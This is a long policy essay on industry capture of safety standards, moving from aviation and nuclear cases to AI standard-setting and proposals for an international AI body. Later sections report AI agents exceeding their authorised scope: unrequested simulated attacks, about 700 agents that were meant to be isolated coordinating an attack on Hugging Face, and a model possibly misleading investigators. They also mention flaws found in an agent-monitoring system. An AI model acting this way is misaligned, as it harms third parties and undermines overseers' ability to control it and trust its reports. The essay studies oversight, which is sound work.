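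A strict standard therefore doesn't prove that industry lacked influence. But CORSIA fits Stigler's theory poorly, because IATA asked ICAO to exempt new airlines temporarily, which helps its members' future competitors.

### How to prove capture

Stigler wanted researchers to infer a policy's real purpose from who gained by it. But nearly every rule benefits somebody, so researchers who look for winners will almost always find some. A retrospective on ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article.

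Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much higher standard of proof. Their definition of capture is close to the OECD's stricter one, but it also requires that the industry intended the result and acted to bring it about. They ask for three things:

- an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
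- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Some famous cases fail this test. In 1927 American radio regulators refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters. Later writers blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out rivals, but Moss and Carpenter report essentially no evidence of capture and say that listeners and manufacturers also supported the decision. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting their standard, but they call the proof of the industry's role there "elusive".

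*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book in The New Rambler, objects that perhaps no case could meet their standard for diagnosing capture without controversy. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are more common. Although their standard suits a historian deciding what happened, it is too demanding for governments designing a new institution, because governments can sensibly guard against a risk before anyone has proved it.

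IATA's public request for the 2020 change to CORSIA's baseline is good evidence of deliberate action. It is much harder to show that the change went against the public interest, because the new baseline was close to what governments had originally expected.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public still gains from the regulation, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. In a simplified version of their later formula, capture is weak if a rule's benefits exceed its ordinary costs plus the loss caused by capture, and strong if they are smaller. If a rule has benefits of 100 and ordinary costs of 60, a capture loss of 15 leaves the public 25 better off, but a loss of 50 leaves it 10 worse off.

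Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. Any capture of ICAO's safety Standards is probably weak, since international flying without common rules would be more dangerous. CORSIA is a harder case, because if it stopped the EU from applying a stricter scheme to long-haul flights, the public might have been better off without it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish capture that keeps out competitors from what they call corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. They think corrosive capture is behind most of the recent complaints. IATA asked for a looser baseline to reduce its members' costs, so its requests would be corrosive capture if they were capture at all.

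Another possibility is cultural capture, in which regulators come to see problems as the industry does. This could easily happen on ICAO's panels, where engineers from companies and governments work together for years. But shared views may only mean that the engineers agree on the facts. Carpenter and Moss would still ask for evidence that companies deliberately shaped those views against the public interest.

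### Who wins when experts write standards

Some scholars think commercial interests matter little in technical committees, because engineers look for the best solution and can agree on it when they see it. Büthe's *Engineers as Visionaries?* discusses a history of standard-setting that takes a similar view and stresses engineers' commitment to the public good.

Büthe and Mattli tested this by surveying companies in five industries in the United States, Britain, Germany, Spain and Sweden in 2001–2002. They received 1,385 responses, mostly about ISO and the IEC. Among European companies, 93% thought standards should be developed first and foremost internationally, compared with 52% of American companies. American companies also reported more often that the first draft of an international standard differed from their current practice. If committees were only looking for the best technical answer,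 a company's nationality should not have mattered this much.

Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how companies organise at home. A European country usually has one national standards body, which tells companies about new proposals and settles on a common position. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies, so its companies hear about proposals later and disagree in public. Most companies in both places said that getting involved early was important to their success.

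Economic power alone does not explain the results. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), in which the two authors summarize their later book, says that American interests tend to prevail in international accounting standards, where American institutions are better at presenting a unified position.

These findings rely heavily on companies' own accounts of why they succeeded, and they concern private stand

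-setting bodies. But ICAO also makes late changes difficult, so early involvement probably matters there too. The findings do not show that standards become less safe, since the loser is often another company. Passengers and people living near airports are in a worse position, because they are usually absent at every stage.

### When influence does least harm

A company might oppose a precaution that the public needs. Suppose a $50 million precaution would prevent an accident that has a 1% chance of happening and would do $10 billion of harm. The precaution is worth $100 million to the public, twice what it costs. A company that would pay for only 40% of the harm values the precaution at $40 million and opposes it. A company that would pay for all of the harm but believes the chance is only 0.1% values it at $10 million and also opposes it.

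This suggests that industry influence does least harm under four conditions:

- Companies bear most of the cost of a failure.
- Their interests diverge, so some of them have a reason to challenge the others.
- Failures are visible, so customers and governments react to them.
- Outsiders can check the data and correct a company that underestimates a danger.

The table applies these conditions to four fields. The ratings are rough judgements.

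| Field | Companies bear the cost? | Interests diverge? | Failures visible? | Outsiders can check? | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft safety | Largely | Often | Yes | Partly | Low |
| Aviation climate rules | Hardly | Sometimes | No | Partly | High |
| Nuclear safety | Partly | Rarely | Only after an accident | Partly | Medium to high |
| Radioactive transport | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Low to medium |

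The battery dispute fits the proposition well. Manufacturers opposed airlines and battery makers, the FAA's tests were available to everyone, and ICAO adopted a ban. CORSIA fits too, since airlines won a looser baseline in a field where they bear little of the damage. Nuclear safety fits only in part. Japan's regulator was far too lenient with TEPCO, but the IAEA made its requirements stricter after Fukushima with industry taking part. The public record on radioactive transport is too thin to tell whether it fits. Four fields are too few to test the proposition properly, especially since some of these cases suggested its conditions in the first place.

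The 737 MAX is the clearest failure. Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid the crashes, which cost it heavily, but it still built an airliner that one faulty sensor could bring down. A large potential loss protects the public only if decision-makers believe it could happen. Boeing assumed that pilots would deal with an MCAS fault in seconds, while the savings from avoiding simulator training were immediate and certain.

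Somebody applying the table in 2017 would have wrongly rated aircraft safety as low risk, although one could still defend the proposition by pointing out that outsiders could not check Boeing's data. The rating suits writing common rules better than approving a single design. Manufacturers, airlines and pilots could all challenge each other's claims when ICAO discussed batteries, but the FAA dealt mainly with Boeing when it certified the MAX, and no competitor was there to ask what would happen if a sensor failed.

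## How much influence do AI developers already have over AI standards?

AI developers probably have more control over the safety rules for their own products than aircraft or reactor builders do, because they write many of the rules themselves. No intergovernmental body sets safety standards for AI as ICAO does for aviation. Private standards organisations and the European Union have begun to write some. Technology companies take part in that work, but they have lost at least one important argument.

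### Seats on the European and international committees

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in schools, courts and critical infrastructure. It leaves the details to harmonised standards, which two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume the company meets the parts of the law that the standard covers.

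CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, and do not publish its membership. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify 143 apparent members.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
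| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The Commission put the total at more than 200, so the list is incomplete, and the group could not confirm everyone's membership. But the Commission agreed at the time that industry was in the majority.

In February 2026, by contrast, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. According to the *STAND Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), these figures came from a questionnaire that asked members which interests they represented. ETUC leads the JTC 21 group that ran the questionnaire.

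Both counts could be right, because industry's share would fall from 55% to 38% if the 24 consultants in the first sample called themselves independent. The Commission did not explain who counted as independent, and consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

More than half of the 54 corporate members of JTC 21 worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each. Google had at least one current employee on it, but Corporate Europe Observatory named nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. The leading developers may have had little reason to join, because JTC 21 works on high-risk uses of AI and a separate code covers the most capable models.

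National standards bodies cast the votes in JTC 21, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. Industry held more than half of the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, and only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the agreed national position, so this did not give Microsoft three votes. But one anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made similar points and turned out to have the same manager. A former employee of the European consumers' organisation had seen something similar on a smaller scale.

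Small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions each have an EU-funded organisation on JTC 21, without a vote. These organisations still have some influence. The one for small businesses, for example, leads the working group drafting the standards on risk management and quality management. But a trade union presentation at a CEN and CENELEC event (2026) described the unions' right to give an opinion as having "limited teeth". To influence the votes, the unions would need an expert in each of 34 national bodies.

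ISO and the IEC jointly run the international committee on AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Nobody seems to have published a count of its members. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, its chair was a vice president of Huawei's research arm, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. A working group's leader judges whether the members have reached consensus, so these positions carry more influence than an ordinary seat.

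### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42's work has affected the European standards. More than a third of the texts under development in JTC 21 in late 2024 closely resembled international ones. Seven of the international texts had a listed editor, and six of those editors worked for companies.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation should manage its AI work, is a fairly good test of influence. A Microsoft employee edited it, and an expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use it for the AI Act's quality management requirements.

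The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because it addresses risks to the organisation, while the AI Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition of risk, a company could have weighed a danger to the public against its own lost profit.

JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. In late 2026 it became the first standard for the AI Act to be cited in the Official Journal, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The companies may still have got part of what they wanted, because JTC 21 had agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line and follow it where possible. The same Microsoft employee also edited the European text. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some participants suspected that companies wanted the delay, though that would be hard to prove. Comparing the two published standards would show how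 much of the international text JTC 21 kept.

Governments also promote their own standards. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, Chinese officials announced in November 2026 that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality whose development China had led. Even after adoption as a European standard, it would create a presumption of conformity only if the Commission cited it for that purpose.

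### Secrecy in JTC 21

In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission replied that it did not have them. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry that September.

The group wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that the conflict-of-interest rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems, depriving JTC 21 of expertise it needs. This is a reasonable objection to barring companies, but it doesn't apply to publishing affiliations, which excludes nobody. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how publishing affiliations would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

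The Commission also argued that the public's right to read finished standards does not cover minutes and drafts, because these are not part of EU law. Outsiders would then see the result but not who had asked for it, as with ICAO's environment committee. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, called on the Commission to make the standards bodies more open.

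The Commission had already proposed new rules in October. The Brussels Times reported in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* that the rules would require wider participation, more transparency and free access to standards developed under EU law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree to them.

### Access to the EU Code of Practice

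The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI matters more to frontier AI developers than JTC 21's standards, because it deals with their models directly. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on safety, transparency and copyright. A developer that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act.

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI from September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment. Model providers also had their own workshops with the experts, the first on 23 October. The Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that providers were the code's main addressees. Formally, developers had less power than trade associations on ICAO's panels, since they did not draft the text or vote on it. But they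 had more access to the experts than the other participants did.

Critics thought companies had too much access. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl had concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules for advanced AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the two groups also took concerns about conflicts of interest in the drafting to the Ombudsman.

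The European Commission described the process as inclusive and transparent. It also confirmed that the separate workshops took place, so the dispute is mainly about whether they were fair and what they changed.

Some evidence suggests that developers changed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The American government also sent the European Commission a letter objecting to the code. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that after the final version appeared in July 2025, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said model providers had "obtained important concessions".

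Benifei had a reason to stress the concessions, because he had wanted a strong code and was arguing that companies now had no excuse to reject it. He also said legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. According to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing, but Meta refused. So the drafters did not give every developer what it wanted.

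Developers also had influence because the code was voluntary. A code that none of them signed would have embarrassed the Commission, much as a carbon scheme without large aviation countries would have embarrassed ICAO. The drafters therefore had a reason to soften a clause if several developers threatened not to sign, though this does not prove that the drafters softened any.

### Experts, money and computing power

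Developers know most about their unreleased models, because only their staff can see how those models behave during training. But people outside these companies also have a good deal of expertise. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and other academics helped lead the work on the code.

The Commission also has its own specialists. In February 2025 about a dozen officials from its AI Office, other units and its research centre reviewed all of JTC 21's draft standards and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. Seven officials were registered as observers on the committee. For earlier standards the Commission had hired the consultancy EY to review drafts, but it ruled this out for AI, where EY had people on JTC 21.

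The largest AI developers have far more money than the groups that represent other interests in standard-setting. The EU pays the four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work on standards across all industries. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of that money has nothing to do with standards, but it buys computing power that few regulators could match. Without that computing power, a regulator cannot repeat a developer's largest experiments to check the results.

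The pay at AI companies makes it harder for governments to hire the people they need. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was talking about a competitor and may have exaggerated, but no civil service could offer anything close to that.

Governments have still recruited some experts from developers. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, as head of AI safety at its new testing institute. Such hires give governments knowledge they would otherwise lack, but officials who hope to return to a company pose the same risk as ICAO's secondees.

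An industry leader can also advise a government without leaving the company. The European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the engineering company Siemens, as its unpaid special envoy for industrial AI, and he is to write a report that covers advanced AI. UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy* reported that the Ombudsman was examining how the Commission had handled possible conflicts of interest. Siemens had lobbied to take some machinery out of the AI Act's scope, though it is not a frontier AI developer. The Commission replied that Snabe's report would be open to public scrutiny.

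### Thresholds and tests that developers design

Frontier AI developers have the most control over rules for dangerous capabilities. A developer typically publishes a safety framework that sets thresholds, such as the point at which a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. It then tests each new model, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and describes the results in a document called a system card.

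Boeing's employees had to judge the 737 MAX against airworthiness standards set by the American government. An AI developer sets most of the thresholds for its own models and also judges whether the models reach them. The EU's Code of Practice only partly changes this, because it requires signatories to have a framework but lets them define their own levels of risk.

A developer can also change its framework. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy on dangerous capabilities and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic may have had good reasons, since pausing alone might only have let a less careful competitor move ahead. But a company bound by a treaty or a national law could not have made that decision on its own.

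Applying a threshold also requires judgement. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, which describes a more serious danger. An outsider would need the detailed test results to check that judgement.

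Measures of how far AI has automated AI research depend even more on the company. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Only Anthropic has the records needed to calculate this figure, and it used its own models to make the ratings. If a future standard required extra precautions once AI led 25% of a developer's research, Anthropic would have to take them. But a slightly stricter definition of "led" could bring its figure below 25% without any change in the research.

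A company's own tests sometimes produce results it does not want. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed its GPT-6 Astra model at the highest risk level in its framework for cyberattacks and restricted access to the model's full cyber capabilities. Later that month, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it shelved the release of the next version, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions probably cost OpenAI sales. They are evidence that a company's own thresholds can restrain it, but not that those thresholds are strict enough.

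Outsiders generally test unreleased models by agreement with the developer, and the results can be unwelcome to the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber safeguards and found that it carried out an unrequested attack in 29% of simulated runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). But a tester who depends on a developer's permission may hesitate to criticise it harshly, and a developer that expects bad results can refuse access.

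### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

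Unlike airlines at ICAO, the companies were parties to the accord, and each could refuse to sign if it disliked a term. An auditor could still provide a useful check, but an auditor that the company chooses and pays will have some of the same reasons to keep quiet as the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

Not all developers oppose binding rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety regulation earlier that month, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A national law could be much stricter than the accord. It could also suit a large developer better than differing state laws, and smaller competitors might struggle with the cost of complying, as Stigler's theory would predict. The public could not judge which effect was likely to be larger without seeing the exact provisions OpenAI wanted.

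Developers can also influence which dangers governments discuss. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an article that repeated his call to slow frontier AI development and proposed legislation. EU ministers responded by calling for more international cooperation, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, a Greek report based on Politico's coverage. Hungary's technology minister argued that governments must act even if the head of just one leading laboratory publishes such an essay.

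The ministers already had AI safety on their agenda, and Hungary had earlier proposed requiring independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories, so the episode is weak evidence that Amodei changed any policy. But few airline executives could get several governments to comment on safety by publishing an article. Amodei could do so partly because he knew about models the ministers had not seen.

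### How AI differs from aviation and nuclear power

The table compares the three industries. The last column is a judgement about how each difference affects AI developers' influence on standards.

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Frontier AI | Effect on developers' influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies | Two large aircraft makers, many airlines | Vendors and utilities in many countries, often state-owned | A few developers, mostly in the United States and China | Increases it |
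| National regulators | Long established, approve designs before use | Long established, license plants | New, or without power to license models | Increases it |
| Speed of change | Designs last for decades | Designs last for decades | New models within months | Increases it |
| Organised workers | Unions with seats at ICAO | Little visible role on IAEA committees | No strong professional union, but some open dissent | Mixed |
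| Rivalry | Strong, with some shared interests | Operators review each other's plants | Strong, with public disagreement | Reduces it |

The concentration of frontier AI companies in a few countries helps those companies because most governments have none to oversee at home. A government in Africa or South America can regulate how people use an AI system, but it cannot easily inspect the laboratory that trained it. The Ethiopian and Indonesian authorities that accepted the 737 MAX were in a similar position, although they could at least rely on an experienced regulator in the country where the aircraft was designed. If Washington and Beijing both want to protect their leading companies, an international body would also find it hard to set a standard that either opposed.

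Because AI lacks established regulators, a new international body would have few experienced officials to recruit and would probably turn to developers or their former staff. When ICAO began its work, governments already employed people who certified aircraft and could send them to its committees. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, dates only from 2024.

AI products change quickly, which puts slow standards committees at a disadvantage. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025, but it did not cite the first until late 2026. European standards take six years on average, and the October proposal aims to reduce this to four. OpenAI took about 13 months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. A standard with detailed tests could therefore be out of date before it applied, and governments may prefer to let developers update their own thresholds. Governments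 could also write requirements that do not depend on a particular model, such as a duty to report serious incidents.

No union of AI researchers has anything like the pilots' and controllers' permanent seats at ICAO. Some employees have still publicly disagreed with their companies. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, NDTV reported. In October, recently departed employees of AI developers testified at a New York City Council hearing, according to KSAT. Unlike the pilots in the MCAS case, these people may know about problems inside a company. But they have no organisation to pay for years of committee work, and their knowledge gradually goes out of date after they leave.

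Rivalry between developers could do more to limit their influence. Meta rejected the EU code that five other developers committed to signing. After Amodei called for slower development in September, Altman agreed, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied the whole industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. A regulator can use such disagreements to learn which precautions are practical, as ICAO could when aircraft makers and airlines disagreed about lithium batteries. Rivalry helps less when every developer would bear the same cost. Airlines compete fiercely, but they agreed through IATA on a looser baseline for CORSIA.

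Industry influence does least harm under four conditions, which frontier AI meets poorly. Developers would bear only part of the cost of a disaster, and outsiders can check little of their data. Developers' interests diverge on some questions. Failures are sometimes visible, but the developer is not always the first to see them. In July 2026 the software company Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

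## What would limit developers' influence in an international AI body?

Developers would have the least influence in an international AI body that could check their claims with its own staff, money and access to models. Rules about who votes would help less, because a government with a vote but no evidence of its own would still have to rely on what developers told it. Governments have begun to build the capacity to check developers' claims, but developers still largely set the terms on which outsiders examine the most capable models.

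### What the main proposals provide

Ho and colleagues left open whether governments alone would run their Advanced AI Governance Organization. They called it "intergovernmental or multi-stakeholder" and thought it might monitor compliance in association with industry groups. They also proposed a scientific commission, with a buffer to separate its experts from policymakers who represent national interests. The buffer would protect the experts from governments but not from companies. The commission would also need people at the cutting edge of the technology, many of whom work for developers.

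*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), two of whose co-authors worked at Microsoft, proposed an organisation that would certify governments, not companies. A developer would presumably answer to its national regulator, and the organisation would judge whether the country met international standards. It might miss a regulator's deference to a company, as the IAEA's 2007 mission to Japan apparently did.

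*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency that would monitor companies and data centres directly. National AI safety institutes would test models, governments would agree on safeguards at summits, and the agency would check compliance. A developer that refused oversight could not accumulate enough advanced chips to train a frontier model, so it would have a strong reason to cooperate.

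Under Belfield's plan, industry would help set the thresholds. The plan builds on governments' promise at the 2024 Seoul summit to identify severe risks together with "the private sector, civil society and academia". Belfield also wanted the agency to both promote AI and make it safe, which would give it the IAEA's conflict of interest from the start.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose giving a network of safety institutes the authority to pause development. They compared proposals to begin oversight when the number of calculations used to train a model reaches a set threshold. The proposed thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a factor of 10,000. A developer that influenced the choice of threshold could keep many models outside the rules.

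*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's plan for a UN-convened agency by 2028 and lists industry capture among the risks any such institution would have to address. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) concludes that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), several proposals instead combine functions from ICAO, the IAEA, the IPCC and others. A new body could likewise draw its safeguards against industry influence from several institutions.

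### Who drafts, comments and approves

The body that approves standards could admit only regulators, as the IAEA's Commission on Safety Standards does. This would keep out company staff and officials whose job is to promote the industry. But few countries have a regulator that can license an AI model, so the body might have few members, or many who could not judge a draft standard. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) suggests a larger role for the institutes, which combine technical staff with government authority.

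Fort rated a group of eleven Seoul signatories, including the EU, high for expertise and responsiveness but low for legitimacy. Fort rated a global group low for expertise and responsiveness but high for legitimacy, and gave safety thresholds for frontier models as an example of work for the smaller group. A developer would find it harder to mislead the governments in the smaller group, but they include the United States, which might defend its own companies.

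The body could also hear from developers without giving them a vote, as the WHO does at its hearings. Taking away the vote would do little by itself, because a company that drafts a text can influence it before anyone votes. A stricter rule would keep developers out of drafting too, but the drafters would then lose engineers who could warn them that a proposed test will not work. They could partly make up for that loss by sending companies written questions and publishing the answers.

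For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, partly because little public information exists on who proposes and drafts them. An international body could publish each comment on a draft, along with its author's employer and the drafters' response. Governments would also have to publish the comments they received at home, because otherwise they could submit a company's request as their own, as can happen at the IAEA. This is probably the cheapest safeguard, though the body would need to withhold some details, such as test questions that a developer could train its model to answer.

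Roberts and Ziosi also argued that traditional standards organisations should leave the newest technical problems to more agile institutions. Some of these already produce guidance, including government institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium. If an international standard relied on a consortium's test, companies would have written part of the standard even if they were banned from drafting it. The disclosure and drafting rules would therefore need to cover any outside document the standard uses.

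### Public money and staff

Independent testing is expensive for a public body but cheap by the AI industry's standards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days at OpenAI (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Fifty investigations on that scale would need about $20 million in credits. OpenAI supplied METR's credits free, and public money would remove the tester's dependence on the developer for them.

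METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work. METR (2026) reported funding commitments of around $71 million over six months, so a non-profit can raise substantial sums. But it cannot require a developer to give it access. A public body could have both secure funding and legal powers. Governments could fund it through taxes or a compulsory levy on developers, as long as the companies had no say in how the money was spent.

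The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that a government can already produce results a developer may not welcome. But the institute had warned, in a statement that Scholefield and colleagues quote, that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Even a well-funded body would therefore have to make judgements that a developer could dispute.

Public salaries would remain far below those at developers, so the body might have to hire specialists for a few years at a time. It might also have to limit which companies they could join next, although strict limits would discourage some specialists from applying.

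### Access to models and records

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much an outside investigation can depend on the company under investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined it at OpenAI's premises. They concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They worked under several limits:

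- OpenAI set the dates they could cover. These left out earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.
- They could request records but could not search OpenAI's systems directly.
- They could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.
- They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR could say whether the missing information was important.

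OpenAI also did more than it had first agreed to, extending the visit from two days to six and supplying 1,196 transcripts after METR pointed out gaps in an earlier set of about 285. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant message board activity.

METR had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. METR also acknowledged that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions.

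An investigator with legal powers would not have to worry about whether developers would invite it back. Experts quoted by Common Dreams said no US government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident, and called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running the models, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching training data. An international body could require governments to guarantee investigators this access after a serious incident.

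The main drawback is a greater risk of theft. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that anyone who gets hold of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can copy and distribute them. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed the theft of one of its access keys for public models, though it believed the attackers obtained no sensitive information. Investigators could reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, as METR did.

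### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and report publicly.

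OpenAI signed its first agreements, with four outside assessors, on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed them but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. If they started on 16 November, they would finish in mid-March 2027, so it is too early to judge the results. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, which would help readers decide how much to trust its findings.

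Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own money.

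Developers have begun to give outsiders more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier assessments. METR and Redwood staff later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found new vulnerabilities.

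Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An international body could avoid some of these disputes by defining in advance what employees may tell its evaluators and protecting those who share it.

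### A second government's full review

A stricter system than aviation's would have a second government fully examine a model before its release abroad, instead of relying mostly on the developer's home regulator. This would be particularly useful if countries accepted models from any country whose government the international body had certified. Ho and colleagues suggested that countries might restrict AI imports from uncertified countries, so certification could give a developer access to a large market even if its home regulator had missed a problem.

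The 737 MAX is the best evidence for a full second review, because EASA's limited review missed the danger. A second AI institute that only reread the developer's test results could repeat the first institute's mistakes, so it would need to design and run its own tests.

Two full reviews would take more staff than one and could delay the release of models that developers now replace within months. Few governments could do the work, and the US or Chinese government might refuse to show a rival a model with military uses. The body could limit the extra staffing and delays by requiring a second review only for the most dangerous models and having both governments test at the same time.

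### Seats for employees, academics and civil society

The pilots' and controllers' experience at ICAO suggests that a seat is of limited use without money to pay specialists for years. An AI body could fund places for developers' employees, academics and civil society groups. If each specialist cost $200,000 a year including travel, 30 would cost $6 million a year. Choosing them would be harder than paying them, because an academic may depend on a developer's research grant and an employee may own shares in the developer. Specialists would have to declare such interests, and companies should not select the employees' representatives.

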